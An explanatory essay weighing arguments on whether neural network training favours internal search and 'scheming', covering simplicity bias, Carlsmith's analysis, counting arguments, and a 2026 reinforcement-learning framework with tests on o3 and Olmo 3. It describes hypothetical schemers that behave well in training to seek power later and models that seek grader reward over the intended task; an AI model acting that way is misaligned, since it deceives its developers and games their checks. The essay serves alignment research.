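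### Does compression favour models that search?

Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term mesa-optimiser in 2019. One of their arguments is that training favours compact solutions, and that a model which searches for good actions can be a compact way to produce complicated behaviour. The argument has four premises:

1. Some tasks require behaviour too varied to store case by case.
2. Training favours solutions with short descriptions.
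3. For some of these tasks, a search procedure together with an objective is shorter than other solutions that work equally well.
4. The network can carry out the search, and training can find weights that do so.

If all four hold, training on such tasks should favour models that search. Such a model's internal objective might still differ from the one its developers trained it on, which is what concerns Hubinger and colleagues.

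A program that searches for a solution can be shorter than a stored copy of that solution. Suppose the route through a maze has 10,000 turns, each left or right, so that listing them takes 10,000 bits. If a program that can find a route through any maze takes 5,000 bits, it is shorter than the list, even if training only ever uses this one maze. For a route of 1,000 turns, the list would be shorter.

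The first premise is well supported. In Wang and colleagues' experiment with invented facts, for example, storing every answer would have taken far more space than the two-step method the models eventually learned.

The second premise is much weaker, because researchers have measured preferences for other properties. Gradient descent can favour small norms, low rank, smooth functions or strong signals, depending on the network. Networks struggle to learn sparse parity and the formula $x^3 + xy^2 + y \bmod 97$, which have short descriptions, but easily learn a staircase function with a longer description. DeMoss and colleagues measured a fall in compressed size, which is closer to what the premise requires, but regularisation could have caused it.

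Random networks tend to compute functions whose lists of outputs compress well, but this evidence also does not show whether training favours models that search. A model that searches and one that does not can give exactly the same outputs, in which case any measure of how well the outputs compress gives both the same score. To predict which one training would produce, we would need to know which occupies more of the weight space, needs smaller weights or is easier for training to reach.

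Grokking offers least support for the third premise. It shows that networks can replace memorised answers with a rule, but a rule does not have to involve search. The Fourier algorithm for modular addition computes its answer directly, without generating and comparing candidate plans. For simplicity bias to favour a mesa-optimiser, search must also be simpler than shortcuts, rules of thumb and direct calculation.

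Whether a learned optimiser is simpler depends on the architecture. Suppose a model needs a million weights to predict how one action changes its surroundings. To look 20 steps ahead, a program can use the same million weights 20 times. An ordinary transformer has separate weights in each layer, so it could need 20 copies, or 20 million weights, to do this in a single pass. The models of Wang and colleagues needed a second copy of their facts for just two steps. A network that reuses its weights, or one that writes out intermediate steps and reads them back, avoids most of this duplication.

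Two studies provide direct evidence for the fourth premise. Jenner and colleagues (2024) found that a chess network represents good moves two turns ahead, and that these representations influence the move it chooses. Bush and colleagues (2025) found that a network trained to push boxes in the game Sokoban forms plans internally, and that changing those plans changes its actions. The Sokoban network applies the same weights repeatedly before each move, which should let it plan with fewer weights. These results show that training can produce planning, but not that a preference for short descriptions was the reason, because planning also earns more reward in both games.

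Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, can also lead away from simple solutions. In a simulated grid world, networks moved in stages from simple behaviour that performed poorly to more complex behaviour that performed better, with complexity measured by the local learning coefficient. Image networks likewise learned simpler solutions first and ended with more complex ones.

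### Simple goals, speed and counting

Carlsmith (2023) examines a related argument about "scheming", in which a model behaves well during training because it expects this to help it gain power later. Almost any long-term goal could give a model that motive. According to the argument, if training favours simple goals, it might therefore produce a schemer with a very simple goal rather than a model with the more complicated goal its developers intended.

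Carlsmith doubts that the saving from a simpler goal would be large. A capable model already has concepts for many possible goals, so specifying one may only require pointing to it. Even if the model had a quadrillion concepts, 50 bits would be enough to give each a separate address. A simpler goal could therefore save at most about 50 bits, a tiny amount in a network with billions of weights.

Schemers are at a disadvantage on speed because they have to do extra reasoning about their situation and how to behave. Hubinger and colleagues similarly expect a penalty on computation to discourage mesa-optimisers, since search takes time. How much this matters again depends on the architecture. A transformer does the same amount of work for each token whatever it computes, so extra reasoning is a disadvantage only if it displaces something useful or requires more text. The disadvantage is clearer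 when training penalises long written reasoning.

Another argument for expecting schemers is that many more goals lead to scheming than do not. Belrose and Pope (2024) object that the same kind of counting would imply that neural networks never generalise. In the Boolean task with 128 possible inputs, 64 of them used for training, there are $2^{64}$ ways to fill in the other answers. Only one is completely right, and most get about half of those answers wrong. Yet trained networks generalise well on this task if the target is simple.

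Hubinger replied that this counts the wrong things. He thinks a sound argument would count programs or parameter settings and give simpler ones more weight, and that it would correctly predict generalisation but might still predict scheming. Carlsmith also distinguishes a strict count, which treats all goals as equally likely, from a looser argument that, because there are so many possible schemers, they deserve some probability unless there is a reason to exclude them.

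The objection refutes the argument from a strict count, and the reply shifts the question to what share of weight settings produces each kind of model. The sampling experiments have measured this only for small networks on simple tasks. They also found that SGD can reach better solutions than typical random weights that fit the same data, so even an accurate count of weight settings would not be enough to predict what training produces.

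Belrose and Pope also question whether networks have a separate place where training can write in a goal. If goals are spread across many habits and rules of thumb, the length of a goal's description is a poor guide to how hard the goal is to learn. This affects Carlsmith's calculation too, because pointing to a concept adds little complexity only if the network has general machinery for pursuing whatever concept is pointed to.

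### Varied reinforcement learning

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make some traits of a model more common during reinforcement learning. The framework does not start from simplicity. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which a model tries to find out what its grader rewards instead of doing the intended task.

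A simplified model shows how this can happen. Suppose a local skill works in only one environment and a general strategy works in all of them. Relative to behaviour that earns nothing, each local skill starts with weight 0.1 and the general strategy with 0.001. The whole training budget can multiply a strategy's weight by $e^{10}$ if the strategy earns reward throughout. With $N$ environments, each local skill gets only its share, $e^{10/N}$. After training, the weights are:

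| Environments | Each local skill | General strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,203 | 22 |
| 2 | 15 | 22 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 22 |

The general strategy starts out 100 times rarer but wins with two or more environments, because it receives updates from all of them. *Physics of RL* reports a similar result in a more detailed toy model. More diverse training environments could offset the effect of making reward-seeking rarer at the start.

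This pressure favours strategies that can be reused across environments, which are not necessarily simple. A complicated strategy that earns reward everywhere can spread while a short trick that works in only one environment disappears. Gradient descent favoured a shared solution for the same reason in the linear network with seven sources and seven outputs. Reward-seeking is not the only reusable strategy, since arithmetic and careful reading also help in many environments. Which general strategy spreads depends on how common each one is at the start and how reliably it earns reward.

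Evidence about reward-seeking in trained models is mixed. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported a test in which they taught versions of o3 that its grader favoured one thing and its users or developers another. Versions from later in reinforcement learning were more likely to do what the grader favoured. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test with the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. The two models were trained differently, so the second result does not refute the first, but it shows that reinforcement learning need not produce this preference. Neither test varied the number of environments while holding computation fixed, as a test of the framework's prediction would require.
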